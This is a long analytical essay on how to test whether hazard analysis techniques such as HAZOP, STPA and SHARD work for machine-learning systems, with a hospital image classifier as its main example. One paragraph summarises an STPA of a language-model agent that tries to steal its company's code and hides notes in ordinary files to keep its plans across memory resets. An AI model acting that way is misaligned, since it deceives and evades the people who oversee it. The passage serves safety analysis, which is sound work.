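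Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, recommend a modified STPA for any software product that uses machine learning. They also observe that developers of such products rarely adopt FMEA or STPA. STPA's track record in aviation and nuclear power may be relevant to these products, but there is little experience of using it on ordinary machine-learning products to confirm this.

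### System hazards and causes inside the model

The optimists and sceptics disagree less than they seem to, because the optimists are mostly discussing whole systems and the sceptics mainly data and models. A reasonable middle position is that a technique's track record carries over better for hazards of the whole system than for causes inside the model.

The method of Qi and colleagues fits this position. They divide the underwater vehicle into three levels, and their analysis at the system level largely follows ordinary HAZOP. For example, applying the guide word "no" to "action" gives the hazard of an erratic trajectory, because a vehicle that does nothing drifts with the current. One cause is missing camera data, and one safeguard is a separate acoustic guidance system. An experienced team could find all of this without knowing anything about neural networks.

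The system-level analysis also identifies misclassification as a cause, but provides no way to find out why it happens. To investigate this, Qi and colleagues use a second level for the development of the model, with nodes such as data collection and labelling, and a third for its internal functions, such as extracting features from an image. They redefine guide words for the second level and need new kinds of node for the third. Their case study illustrates where they found traditional HAZOP insufficient, but does not measure how well HAZOP works at each level.

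The hospital's classifier has three possible outputs, and a patient either needs treatment or doesn't, so there are six combinations. Four can cause harm: All-Clear or Re-Image for a patient who needs treatment, and Treatment or Re-Image for one who doesn't. The list would be the same if a radiologist or a conventional program made the decision. Guide words about repetition and timing help analysts find further hazards, such as the loop of repeated scans, again without considering how the network works internally.

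The cause of a false All-Clear depends on the type of decision-maker. A radiologist may be tired, a conventional program may contain a wrong threshold, and the network may have been trained on few images from one type of scanner. The cause also affects which controls will work. A second reader may help with tiredness, but a second network trained on the same images may repeat the first one's mistakes. Of the three output claims in Bloomfield and colleagues' template, a long record gives more support to the claim that the analysis identifies all relevant scenarios than to the claims about causes and controls.

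Some of the older evidence would be discouraging even if it carried over in full. Suokas and Pyy expected established techniques to identify human and organizational failures less often than physical ones. In machine learning, human and organizational failures include labelling errors, forgotten preparation steps and poor data management.

The middle position has limits at the system level too. Suppose the hospital replaced the classifier with a language model that wrote free-text advice to doctors. The team could no longer list the possible outputs, and some hazards would depend on abilities that nobody had discovered yet. Machine learning can also change how people behave. One defeater in the 2021 templates is that a machine's decision may sway the operator reviewing it. A team that treated the radiologist's check as independent could therefore miss a hazard, even though finding it wouldn't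 require looking inside the model. The position works best for systems with a fixed set of outputs, a familiar task and a well-defined setting, which is also where York's guidance most supports using standard techniques.

Suppose good measurements show that a technique finds 80 per cent of what matters on conventional systems, and that this rate carries over to everything outside the model and its training data. If 30 per cent of what matters on the new system lies in the model and its training data, the technique finds at least 56 per cent of the total (0.7 × 0.8). If it also finds everything there, it finds 86 per cent. The technique's record on conventional systems can't narrow this range, and the 30 per cent is itself a guess until someone investigates the model.

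### How model updates cut the record short

An analysis technique builds up a useful record only if the hazards it misses are eventually discovered. Model updates reduce the time available for that. A conventional system may stay unchanged for years, so a missed hazard has many chances to appear. An update to a machine-learning model removes some hazards before anyone has noticed them and may introduce new ones.

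Suppose the analysts miss a hazard that would take, on average, ten years of operation at one hospital to discover. If the system runs unchanged for 20 years, the chance that someone discovers the hazard is 1 − e⁻², or about 86 per cent. Now suppose the developer updates the model every three months, and each version has one such hazard, which the next update removes. The chance of discovering any particular hazard is then only about 2.5 per cent. Over 20 years, the 80 versions would have 80 missed hazards, and people would discover about two of them. The other 78 would never count against the technique. The two discoveries would also be less useful, because fixing one version's hazard would not protect patients from the next version's.

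Hazards of the whole system are easier to learn about because many of them remain after updates. If the hospital's software sometimes attaches a result to the wrong patient record, replacing the neural network doesn't fix the problem, so experience with every version helps to reveal it. Updates therefore most weaken the evidence about causes inside the model, where the older track record is also least relevant.

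Deploying a system widely can make up for a short period of service. If 100 hospitals ran the same version for three months, they would accumulate 25 years of operation, and the chance that at least one of them discovered the hazard would be about 92 per cent. This works only if the hospitals use the same system in similar conditions and share their reports. Besides the model itself, language-model services can differ in their system prompts, retrieved documents, filters and request routing, among other things (Zhao, 2026, *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*). So even if two hospitals buy the same model, it may not be valid to combine their operating time.

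Zhao also distinguishes between changes in the service, in how people use it, and in how assessors judge failures, since each can invalidate a different part of the evidence. If a hospital starts counting Re-Image loops as failures, for example, reported failures will rise even if the classifier is no worse. Zhao recommends stating in each reliability claim which version and conditions it covers and which changes require a new assessment. A hospital could do the same for its hazard analysis, so that it can match later incident reports with the version the analysts examined.

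This depends on knowing when the model has changed. Lee and colleagues point out that many applications rely on models that another company maintains and may update without notice. The hospital could then keep adding months to a service record that ended with the update. Chambers writes that reassessment at fixed intervals or after specified events can miss risks that vary over time. The developer of an adapted technique needs experience with machine-learning systems to build a record for the new guide words, but updates to those systems keep interrupting that record.

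## What can a critical review of a technique establish?

A critical review judges a technique by its assumptions, scope and prompts, so it needs neither accidents nor years of service. The developer can complete one before the system enters operation and repeat it when the model changes. The reviewers can work in five steps:

1. State the technique's theory of how accidents happen.
2. List the assumptions behind the technique and the information that analysts need to use it.
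3. Set its prompts against a list of known ways in which this class of system causes harm.
4. Record every known failure that the prompts do not lead to.
5. Decide whether to adapt the technique, supplement it with another, or reject it.

The theory of accidents behind a technique shows which hazards analysts are likely to miss, however carefully they work. HAZOP looks for deviations from the design intent, while Leveson and Thomas designed STPA to also cover unsafe interactions between components that work correctly. A reviewer who expects a classifier to cause harm even when it behaves as its developers intended therefore has a reason to doubt HAZOP before examining its guide words.

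Sometimes the second step settles the question without a trial. Pumfrey (1999), in *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses*, surveyed the techniques available for computer systems before developing SHARD, the relative of HAZOP with five guide words. FMEA starts from a list of ways that parts can fail, and he found no good model of basic software failures that could supply one. He then took a published fault tree template for a single program statement that stores a value in memory, and added a few of the hardware faults that could make the value unsafe. The tree for that one statement was so large that analysing even a short program this way would be impossible.

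Pumfrey proposed nine principles for designing analysis techniques, which reviewers can also use as questions. Some are practical requirements that a technique be simple, use concepts engineers already know, and produce results in time to influence the design. He also argued that a well-defined method matters more than a good notation, because a way of drawing results doesn't help anyone find hazards. He judged methods by how easily engineers could learn them, and HAZOP did best.

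Another principle is that the technique's role should be clear. Pumfrey distinguished projective analysis, in which people imagine failures early to set requirements, from confirmatory analysis, which checks what the developers have built. He had seen software companies use projective analysis as evidence that finished software was safe, although nobody had shown that the real failures matched the imagined ones. Similarly, a HAZOP of the hospital's image classifier can produce a requirement for handling blurred scans, but it can't show that the trained network meets that requirement.

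### Choosing the reviewers

A review of HAZOP for the classifier would need someone who knows HAZOP well, an engineer who has trained this kind of network, a radiologist, and someone who has investigated hospital incidents. None of them should have invented the technique or have a deadline that depends on the result. Each reviewer should write down the gaps they see before the group discusses them, because groups tend to work towards consensus and may settle on the most confident member's view.

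*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes the largest recent example, a review of STPA for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). About 20 specialists from the FAA, the European and Brazilian regulators, the United Nations' civil aviation agency and NASA took part. Early participants wrote the evaluation questions before the group studied STPA. The specialists then learned the technique and applied it to real systems that other teams had already analysed by standard methods. They compared both sets of results with safety problems that had emerged in service, which neither they nor the earlier teams had known about.

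The specialists found real flaws that the earlier teams had overlooked, and more than two-thirds of respondents agreed on each survey question. Hiding the known problems until the end was a particular strength because it stopped people from working backward from the answer. But when asked about the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, participants already knew what the aircraft's automation and human factors problems were. Most believed that STPA would have caught those problems more reliably than current practice.

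The review was less independent than its list of participants suggests. John Thomas, the lead author, also co-wrote the STPA handbook, and John Van Houdt was one of the project's sponsors at the FAA. Reviewers need an expert to explain the technique, and that expert will often be an advocate, so it would be safer for someone else to choose the test systems and write up the results. The survey questions were also mainly about whether STPA adds something to current practice and whether organizations should adopt it, but a technique can improve on current practice and still miss too much.

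### HAZOP and the hospital classifier

Suppose the hospital now has a clinician confirm each of the classifier's results before anyone acts on it. The reviewers choose four known kinds of failure: label error, distribution shift, confident misclassification, and over-reliance by clinicians. Alexander and colleagues divide distribution shift, in which operational data comes to differ from development data, into three types, so the table below has six rows. The reviewers compare these failures with HAZOP's standard guide words: "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse", "other than", "early", "late", "before" and "after".

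| Known failure | Nearest standard prompt | Does it lead there? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels on training images | "Other than", applied to the labels | Only if the diagram shows the labelling |
| Change in the images | "Other than", applied to the incoming image | Yes, if the team has defined which images are suitable |
| Change in the mix of patients | "More", applied to the share who need treatment | Only if the team treats the share as a property to examine |
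| Change in which diagnosis is correct | None | No |
| Confident misclassification | "Other than", applied to the result | To the wrong result, but not to the misplaced confidence |
| Over-reliance by clinicians | "No" or "less", applied to the clinician's check | To a missing or weak check, but not to the reason for it |

Applying the guide word "other than" to the network's result leads the team to the most obvious harm, an all-clear for a patient who needs treatment. But if the cause is a tired annotator who marked some diseased training images as healthy, a diagram that starts at the scanner does not show it. Once someone adds the labelling to the diagram, the ordinary guide words work well.

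A change in the mix of patients is easy to miss because every individual image can look ordinary. Suppose the network misses one in ten patients who need treatment. If 1 per cent of patients need treatment, it produces one false All-Clear per 1,000 patients. If the hospital starts accepting referrals from a specialist clinic and the share rises to 5 per cent, the network produces five per 1,000. HAZOP teams usually consider one flow at a time, so they would have to think of the patient mix as a property of that flow before they could apply the guide word "more" to it.

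The correct diagnosis can also change while everything in the diagram stays the same. Doctors might learn that they should treat a kind of small growth they used to leave alone. The scanner, images and network would be unchanged, but some results that were right last year would now be wrong. No standard guide word covers the possibility that the design intent itself is out of date.

The network's confidence score affects whether a safeguard works. A team that identifies a wrong result may write down "clinician takes extra care with doubtful cases" and consider the problem dealt with. That safeguard fails if the network gives a wrong result with a high confidence score, as it might for a disease that was rare in its training data. If the team lists the score as a separate item, applying "more" to it leads directly to this problem.

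Over-reliance grows when the classifier works well. After 500 correct results, a clinician may glance at the next image instead of studying it. Alexander and colleagues warn that people may stop cross-checking a system that is only meant to advise them. They add that the human needs an independent way to reach a decision, and that when things go wrong, investigators must not automatically blame someone who disregarded the system's advice. A team can use HAZOP's guide words to find that the check is missing or weak, but HAZOP's theory of deviations gives them little help with a check that weakens because everything else is going well. STPA is better suited to this. One participant in the FAA project valued the question "why would the controller believe it's a good idea to command that action". Here the controller is the clinician, and the answer is that the classifier has nearly always been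 right.

The team should adapt HAZOP and supplement it with STPA for the clinician's part. Adapting HAZOP means extending the diagram to cover labelling and training, adding patient mix and confidence scores to the properties the team examines, and adding a guide word such as "outdated". Most of these changes concern what the team applies the guide words to, so a safety case that mentions only the guide words would leave them out.

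This comparison probably overstates how well HAZOP works. The reviewers started with a failure and searched for a prompt that could lead to it, whereas analysts start with the prompt and don't know what they are looking for. A stricter reviewer would count a prompt only if an ordinary team could hardly answer it without considering the failure. By that standard, unmodified HAZOP would get credit for at most one row of the table, the change in the images.

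### Better prompts and longer lists

In *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, Molloy and McDermid (2022) reviewed techniques in this way for vehicles that use machine learning to interpret camera images. Their theory of accidents is that the vehicle's decision-making system has to treat the perception system's picture of the world as true, so danger arises when that picture differs significantly from reality. They saw merit in STPA for the whole vehicle but preferred to follow the flow of information through the perception system. They used HAZOP's original guide words instead of SHARD's because SHARD implicitly assumes simple flows, such as single numbers, and camera images are much richer.

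They then considered each guide word and kept most of them, but with new interpretations. "More", for example, now covers a case where a system that guides aircraft on the ground detects the joins in the concrete as well as the painted lines. "Reverse" became a change of sign, such as reporting that a pedestrian is walking towards the car instead of away from it. They dropped "before" and "after" because they cared about what was in the picture of the world, not the order in which the system identified it.

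Molloy and McDermid also added the guide word "intermittent", for objects that the system detects, loses and detects again, or whose classification keeps changing, as happened in the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software repeatedly reclassified Elaine Herzberg as she crossed the road, and each time it discarded the history of her movement. It identified her as a pedestrian only 1.2 seconds before the impact. They accept that a team might identify this failure using "no", but argue that a separate guide word explicitly encourages people to consider it.

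The hospital could not simply copy their list. "Intermittent" might be useful, since two scans of the same patient taken minutes apart could produce different results. But the order of events matters in a hospital, and "after" is the natural prompt for finding errors in that order. If an old scan's result arrives after a new one's and replaces it, the patient's record will be wrong.

The revised guide words are also better for describing wrong outputs than for finding their causes. The worked tables for a lane-keeping system repeatedly give "incorrect interpretation of camera data" as a cause. Label error, distribution shift and overconfidence could all produce it, and each needs a different remedy. Elsewhere in the paper, Molloy and McDermid list three sources of uncertainty in a trained model: how well it fits, the quality of the input data, and whether people are using it outside its intended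 scope. Asking about each source whenever that cause appears would make the tables more useful.

Molloy and McDermid had not yet tested whether their guide words help teams find more problems. They planned to get initial feedback by applying the method to a small delivery robot in a university building. They also anticipate the objection that competent designers would catch these problems anyway, and reply that such malfunctions keep appearing in deployed vehicles.

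Pumfrey's trials of SHARD give reviewers reason not to close every gap with another guide word. He began with a fairly large set of tightly defined guide words, intended to give analysts concrete guidance. In the early case studies, analysts thought of important deviations that did not fit any of the definitions, and he went back to a smaller, more general set. A long list can also make people complacent, an attitude he describes as "we've done all the guide words so we must have thought of everything".

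A review on paper would probably have favoured the longer list, because it matched more of the known failures. The list's drawback appeared only when engineers used it. The engineers in the case studies almost always knew about the most significant problems before the formal analysis began, and some resented spending a lot of time confirming them. Reviewers should therefore give more credit to prompts that lead to less obvious failures.

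### From the technique to a particular analysis

A favourable review of STPA doesn't show that the hospital's team applied it well. Sadeghi's 15 tests, which she developed from theories of validation in related fields, address that problem. SAE's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025) is simpler to check against because it defines the terminology, steps and expected deliverables. Both help to distinguish a technique's faults from its users' mistakes. If many competent teams follow the standard and their analyses fail the same test, the fault probably lies in the technique.

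In their work on quantitative risk assessment (QRA), Rae and colleagues arranged their catalogue of flaws into a maturity model with a series of levels. An assessment reaches a level only if it has none of the flaws in the levels below, so one basic flaw keeps it at the bottom however good the rest is. Reviewers of a hazard analysis technique could adopt the same rule. If HAZOP had excellent prompts for scanner faults but none for labelling errors, an average score would hide the gap.

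Rae and colleagues also ask whether people who attempt a QRA are likely to do it well enough to support the claims they want to make. This question is useful for any technique, since one that works only when a few specialists apply it may not suit an ordinary project. For example, Thomas and Van Houdt advise that STPA teams need a facilitator with years of experience leading large STPA projects. A hospital supplier may struggle to find one who also understands neural networks.

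### How far to trust the experts

A critical review depends on expert judgement, and experts have a poor record in a related task, estimating the risk of rare, major accidents. *Forecasts or fortune-telling* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) examined research from several fields and found no support for the assumption that experts are better at this than other people. Experts tend to give narrower ranges than lay people without being more accurate. In one experiment, insurance underwriters did only slightly better than lay people, even on mortality risks like those they assessed at work.

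Rae and Alexander argue that experts have seen too few major accidents to generalize from, and that they rarely learn whether their estimates were right, so experience doesn't make those estimates better. The research is also weak. An earlier review of eight studies comparing experts with lay people found that none showed whose estimates were more accurate. The evidence therefore leaves open whether experts are better.

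Judging a technique is partly a different task. If a reviewer says that none of the technique's prompts would lead an analyst to consider labelling errors, anyone can check this by going through the guide words and the diagram. The reviewer also has to know that wrong labels can teach a network to give wrong answers. Rae and Alexander think it plausible that expert judgement deserves special weight for "well understood local causal mechanisms" like this one.

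A reviewer who concludes that the adapted HAZOP will find enough of the classifier's hazards is predicting how future teams will perform on hazards that nobody has listed. The reviewer will seldom find out whether the prediction was right. An assessor should therefore give more weight to the specific gaps that a review identifies than to its overall verdict that the technique is adequate.

Group discussion helps people find gaps for a similar reason. Rae and Alexander describe problems whose answer is obvious once somebody has found it, so one person can persuade the rest of the group. Finding a gap is often a problem of this kind, although estimating risk is not. A radiologist can convince everyone in the room that a gap exists by describing a patient whom none of the prompts would protect, but nobody can show in the same way that no gaps remain.

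Reviewers can compare the prompts only with failures they know about. Alexander and colleagues knew of no generally accepted list of typical machine-learning errors, even for modern neural networks alone. One catalogue they cite covers a wide variety of failures but isn't presented as exhaustive. If the developers and reviewers have read the same papers and heard about the same incidents, both may overlook the same failures, and the reviewers won't notice the gap. Starting from the developer's documents adds another problem, because experts pay more attention to whatever a briefing describes in detail. Reviewers should therefore look for information themselves, including incident reports from other hospitals.

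These limits weaken a favourable review more than an unfavourable one. Rae and colleagues argue similarly that large disagreements between teams count against the accuracy of QRA, but that agreement doesn't prove it accurate. Likewise, a technique must lead analysts to the known failures if the safety case relies on it for those failures, but doing so isn't enough to make it adequate.

Suppose, for illustration, that an adequate technique has a 90 per cent chance of passing a review, and an inadequate one has a 60 per cent chance because the reviewers' list of known failures omits many that the technique misses. An assessor who starts with 50 per cent confidence that the technique is adequate should move to 60 per cent if it passes and 20 per cent if it fails. With a better list, an inadequate technique might have only a 20 per cent chance of passing, and a pass would then raise the assessor's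 confidence to about 82 per cent. Improving the list is therefore one of the best ways to make a favourable review stronger evidence.

Even a clear gap does not prove that a team would miss the hazard. The hospital's engineers may already know about labelling errors, as the engineers in Pumfrey's case studies knew about their main problems. The developer can still argue that the analysis covered those errors, but has to support the argument with evidence of what these engineers know, because another team using the same technique might not know it.

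## What tests can show that a technique works on machine-learning systems?

A critical review can identify gaps in a technique's prompts, but it can't measure how much a team using the technique would miss. Measuring that requires comparing the team's results with hazards the team could have overlooked. Most of the published analyses of AI systems discussed below lack such a comparison, so they show that people could apply the technique but not that it is adequate.

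A tester can replay known incidents, plant flaws for analysts to find, give the same system to separate teams, compare techniques on one system, or count the hazards that emerge after the analysis. All five tests can make a technique look better than it is.

### Replaying known incidents

In a replay test, analysts apply the technique to systems that later had incidents. For each incident, the tester describes the system as its developers understood it beforehand. Analysts who have not heard of the incident work from that description, and a judge compares their results with the incident report. The tester should decide in advance what counts as a match. Suppose a hospital buys a new scanner whose images look unlike the training data, and the classifier returns All-Clear for several patients who need treatment. An analyst who wrote "wrong output" has found the hazard but not its cause, so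 the tester needs a rule for whether that counts.

Suppose the analysts find 48 out of 60 incidents, a rate of 80 per cent. A different 60 incidents would probably have given a slightly different rate. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, allows for this. If *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of incidents, and *z* is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, the limits are

[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

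For 48 out of 60, the interval is about 68 to 88 per cent. If the safety case requires a technique that finds at least 80 per cent, this result doesn't settle whether the technique is good enough. The analysts would have to find 54 of the 60 to raise the lower limit to about 80 per cent.

The formula also assumes that the incidents are independent. If they came from 20 products, three from each, a team might find or miss all three incidents from a product, depending on how well it understood that product. With a correlation of 0.5 between incidents from the same product, 60 incidents provide only as much information as about 30 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 63–90 per cent.

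Hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable a known outcome was, is harder to deal with because a larger sample doesn't reduce it. A judge who has read about the new scanner can easily see how applying the guide word "other than" to the incoming image would have led to it, but an analyst working beforehand would have had to think of that scanner among dozens of other possibilities. If the judge was too generous in 12 of the 48 cases, the correct rate is 60 per cent, with an interval of about 47 to 71 per cent. The original interval doesn't account for this error because it allows only for chance.

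Using real analysts who don't know the answer removes much of the problem, although the judge can still read too much into a vague entry. To check for this, the test can include a few invented incidents that the system's design rules out. A judge who finds matches for many of them is being too generous.

The incidents must also be new to the technique's designers. Molloy and McDermid illustrated their guide word "intermittent" with the fatal crash in Tempe, so that crash would be a poor test of their method. Machine-learning engineers follow the same rule when they test a network on images that weren't in its training data. The simplest safeguard is to use only incidents that became public after the designers published their prompts. This may leave few incidents for a new technique. Public reports of AI incidents also often describe the harm without explaining why the model failed. With such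 a report, the tester can check whether the analysts found the hazard, but not whether they found its cause.

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Simon Mylius cites work at Google that resembles a replay. Two engineers spent five months, part-time, applying STPA to service reliability. They found defects whose early discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That is an impressive result for so little work, but the total number of major incidents isn't given. Preventing four would be strong evidence for the technique if there were five in total, but not if there were fifty.

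### Planting flaws for analysts to find

A tester can plant flaws in a design or its supporting documents and give the altered version to analysts who don't know what has changed. The tester knows exactly how many flaws were planted. In the documents for the hospital's classifier, the tester might remove the step that checks a patient's identity, allow an old result to overwrite a new one, or state that engineers used the same images to train the classifier and the program that checks its results.

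If a team finds 15 of 20 planted flaws, its detection rate is 75 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 53 to 89 per cent. The tester can also use this rate to estimate how many genuine hazards the system has. If the team found 30 genuine hazards, and these were as easy to find as the planted flaws, the system should have about 40. But if the planted flaws were easier to find and the team found only half of the genuine hazards, the system has 60. Planted flaws will probably be easier to find, because testers can plant only flaws they can think of, and analysts with similar training are likely to think of the same ones.

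With machine learning, the tester can plant a flaw in the model as well as in the paperwork. For example, the tester could relabel some diseased images from one scanner as healthy, train the network on them, and confirm that it now misses more disease on that scanner. For the test to be fair, the analysts need a clue, such as a labelling log showing that one person labelled all of that scanner's images and nobody checked them. Without one, they could raise wrong labels only as a general possibility.

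This approach would suit a proposal in Journal of System Safety's *Assessing the Safety of Intelligent Systems* (2023). In an article on hazard analysis for data sets, Carter, Chan and colleagues suggest an FMEA of the training data, in which analysts consider failures in the data's features, sources and signals. Analysts would do this before data collection so that the developer can prioritize the features that matter most for safety. The developer would later compare the data set with the analysis and deal with any gaps, for instance by adding synthetic data or placing a new requirement on another part of the system.

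Carter and colleagues present the idea to start a discussion and do not report a trial. Their example table comes from CV-HAZOP, an existing catalogue of computer vision hazards with 1,469 entries. The table illustrates how a data analysis might look, but it can't show how many dangerous gaps a team would find. A developer could test that by training several copies of a network, each without a particular kind of image, and measuring which omissions make the network worse. Analysts who hadn't seen the results would try to predict them. A similar test of HAZOP would be too expensive because it would require building several chemical plants.

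### Giving the same system to separate teams

When two teams analyse the same system without conferring, any real hazard that only one team lists is one the other missed. Suppose each team lists 30 real hazards and 18 appear on both lists. Together they have found 42, so neither team can have found more than 30/42, or 71 per cent, of the total. This upper limit holds without the independence assumption behind capture-recapture, provided that somebody has removed entries that aren't real hazards and matched the rest correctly.

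The teams' agreement gives no lower limit, because both may have the same blind spot. This is especially likely if the tester gives them the same diagram. Two teams starting from Qi and colleagues' workflow diagram, which had no labelling step, could easily have agreed on a list that omitted labelling errors. Letting each team interview the developers and draw its own diagram would be better, because deciding what to include is part of the analysis. At least one team should also include people with a different background, such as clinicians or data annotators.

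### Comparing techniques on one system

A randomized comparison can test whether HAZOP guide words adapted for machine learning help teams find hazards. The tester can randomly assign some teams to the original version of HAZOP and others to the adapted one, give them the same information and time, and score every team's list against the same set of hazards. That set could combine planted flaws, known incidents and whatever the teams themselves find.

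One team for each version is not enough. Suppose the old version finds 50 per cent of the hazards on average and the new one finds 65 per cent, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between teams using the same version. With one team per version, the old version will come out ahead about one time in seven. The tester would need seven or eight teams per version to have an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result. That requires many safety engineers, which may be why so many comparisons involve students or single analysts.

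Even a well-designed comparison only ranks the techniques. If the new version finds 65 per cent, it is better than the old one but may still be inadequate.

The mammography study by Stefanakos and colleagues used both SHARD and STPA but did not compare them. The researchers worked with radiographers, engineers and patient representatives to describe the robot's job in eight stages. They first used SHARD to look for technical and procedural deviations at each stage. They then used STPA to look for unsafe actions by radiographers and patients, and deliberately left out technical faults that SHARD had already covered.

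The two analyses led Stefanakos and colleagues to tighten all 19 of the robot's original requirements and add eight more. They credit three of the new requirements to SHARD, three to STPA and two to both. These counts don't show that the techniques are equally effective, because each was used for a different task. Stefanakos and colleagues think either technique alone would probably have missed some hazards. That is plausible, but the way they divided the work made it almost inevitable that each would contribute something.

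The study is good evidence that the technique can be applied, because the new requirements are specific enough to build and test. One requires the X-ray to stay locked until the patient's posture is stable, the robot's arms are still, and both the patient and the radiographer have agreed to proceed. But the researchers analysed a model of the workflow rather than a robot in clinical use, and they had no independent list of hazards to check their results against. They describe the requirements as inputs to later testing, not as guarantees of safety.

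Mylius applied STPA to a language-model agent that helps an AI company with its research and might try to steal the company's code. He started from a published sketch of a safety case for this situation. His analysis lists six kinds of loss and refers to 18 hazards, but he follows only one of each to illustrate the method. He works out how four unsafe control actions could occur. In one scenario, staff detect an attempt to steal code but delay shutting down the agent because they are under pressure to finish a project. In another, the agent hides notes in ordinary files so that it can remember its plans after the system resets its memory.

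These additions to the sketch are useful, and they include organizational causes that a purely technical analysis could easily overlook. But they don't show that STPA is adequate. The sketch wasn't meant to be exhaustive, so it was easy to improve on. Mylius also took the hazards from an assumed threat model, so the demonstration mainly concerns STPA's ability to find causes. He acknowledges that other systematic techniques might have found the same causes.

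Mylius recommends a pilot in which one or two people at an AI company apply STPA to a real threat, track the cost, and compare the results with those of the company's current methods. That would come closer to a test, especially if a second group spent the same amount of time extending the current analysis. Without that group, the company couldn't tell how much of any improvement came from STPA and how much from the extra work.

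### Counting what the analysis missed

For the last test, the developer saves a dated copy of the hazard list before testing begins. Whenever testing, simulation or operation reveals a hazard, someone independent checks whether it was on that list. If it wasn't, they work out whether the technique failed to prompt the analysts, the analysts ignored the prompt, or the system has changed since the analysis.

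Suppose the hospital's analysts list 40 hazards. Testing and the first six months of use reveal 15, of which 12 were on the list. The detection rate is 12 out of 15, or 80 per cent, with an interval of about 55 to 93 per cent. This calculation leaves out the 28 listed hazards that nobody has yet encountered. Counting them as successes would raise the rate to 40 out of 43 known hazards, or 93 per cent, and would let analysts improve their score by adding far-fetched entries to the list.

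The 80 per cent figure can also be too high, because testers often design their tests from the hazard list, which makes listed hazards more likely to turn up than unlisted ones. Some testers should therefore work without seeing the list. The developer should also record how much testing the testers did, because three missed hazards after a week of testing are much more worrying than three after a year. Such a figure can instead be too low, as in Suokas and Pyy's study, because hazards that engineers have already eliminated don't turn up.

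*Embracing Machine Learning in Safety Assurance in Healthcare* (Jia, 2021) describes a case where testing confirmed a predicted hazard. A reinforcement learning model recommended doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. Jia applied SHARD, a hazard analysis technique, to the clinical workflow and identified sudden dose changes as a hazard. She compared the model's recommendations with those of clinicians and found that the model did make many sudden changes. Training the model with a safety requirement on dose changes reduced the number of sudden changes, but the model's estimated performance was then lower.

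Jia concludes that established methods remain appropriate and effective for machine learning in representative healthcare settings. The case study supports "appropriate", since the analysis led to a real improvement in the model. "Effective" is harder to justify, because the study covers only one major hazard and doesn't count the hazards that SHARD missed. Jia also considers it very difficult or impossible to use SHARD on the inner workings of a complex neural network, because SHARD follows flows of data between parts with distinct functions, and a network's layers are too interconnected and its individual neurons too simple for that.

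In another case study, Jia checked an analysis against hospital records. The system was ordinary clinical practice, not a machine-learning product, but the method would work for either. Patients who take beta-blockers, a type of heart drug, should normally continue them after chest surgery to reduce the risk of an irregular heartbeat. Jia used SHARD to identify reasons a patient might not get the drug. For example, a nurse might withhold it because the patient has low blood pressure, possibly from an epidural.

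She then used machine learning to look for statistical relationships in the records of 7,202 hospital encounters. Among patients who had taken beta-blockers before chest surgery, those with low blood pressure had a 24 per cent chance of receiving them afterwards, compared with 45 per cent for the others. This is consistent with the predicted cause. But the records showed no direct relationship between epidurals and low blood pressure, although having an epidural was related to whether the patient received the drug. Jia suggests that nurses who know about the epidural may withhold the drug as a precaution, even if the patient's blood pressure is normal. The SHARD table did not contain that explanation, and she recommends asking clinicians whether it is right.

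This is closer to a test of an analysis than the other healthcare examples, because the data could have contradicted the predictions and partly did. However, it tested only a few predictions. The model used six variables, which Jia had chosen based on the SHARD analysis, and her data did not cover other predicted causes such as understaffing and equipment failure. A cause that neither the analysts nor the hospital had thought to record could not have appeared in the results. The blood pressure figure was also a single morning reading, and statistical relationships of this kind don't establish causation.

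Researchers could run the full test on a system already in hospitals. Jia, Verrill and colleagues (2025), in *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis*, examine software that searches biopsy images for cancer, as part of a study at three National Health Service trusts in England. Regulators had already approved the software, but hospitals differ in their working practices and other computer systems, so installing it can create hazards that its developer could not have foreseen. The researchers therefore mapped the clinical workflow, identified its hazards, traced their causes and consequences, and built a safety case for using the software there.

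Jia and colleagues worked with a real deployment, which provides stronger evidence of applicability than a study of a prototype could. Their approach doesn't by itself measure how many hazards the analysis missed, but the hospitals have to keep monitoring the software, so someone could compare the problems they report with the original hazard list. The three trusts would collect this evidence faster than one hospital could if they used the same reporting rules.

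### When language models do the analysis

*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) warns that the number of items STPA produces can grow exponentially, and proposes using language models for the repetitive parts. It suggests that this may "help ensure consistency in hazard identification". Hong and colleagues also use language models in their modified STPA. Mylius argues that systematic techniques make such automation more practical because they divide the work into small steps that people can check.

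In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of model matters. In their tool, a language model first proposes the losses, hazards and control structure. For each control action in that structure, ordinary software then creates four slots, one for each way a control action can be unsafe in STPA. The model must fill each slot with an unsafe control action or explain why none applies. The researchers call this completeness by construction, since the model can't skip a slot.

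In one study, five models analyzed an automatic braking system, an infusion pump and a landing controller for drones. The models followed the same procedure with the same settings, but their thoroughness differed more than threefold. GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better, but a developer can't assume that two models following the same procedure will be equally thorough.

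The three systems were conventional, but Tetteh and colleagues also had four models analyse the hazard analysis tool itself, which is an AI system. They checked the results for eight principles of good governance, such as logging every call to the model and recording which version produced each result. They had derived these principles from their own STPA of such tools.

| Model | Unsafe control actions | Safety constraints | Governance principles found, out of 8 |
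|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48 | 38 | 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 48 | 25 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 128 | 125 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 248 | 241 | 8 |

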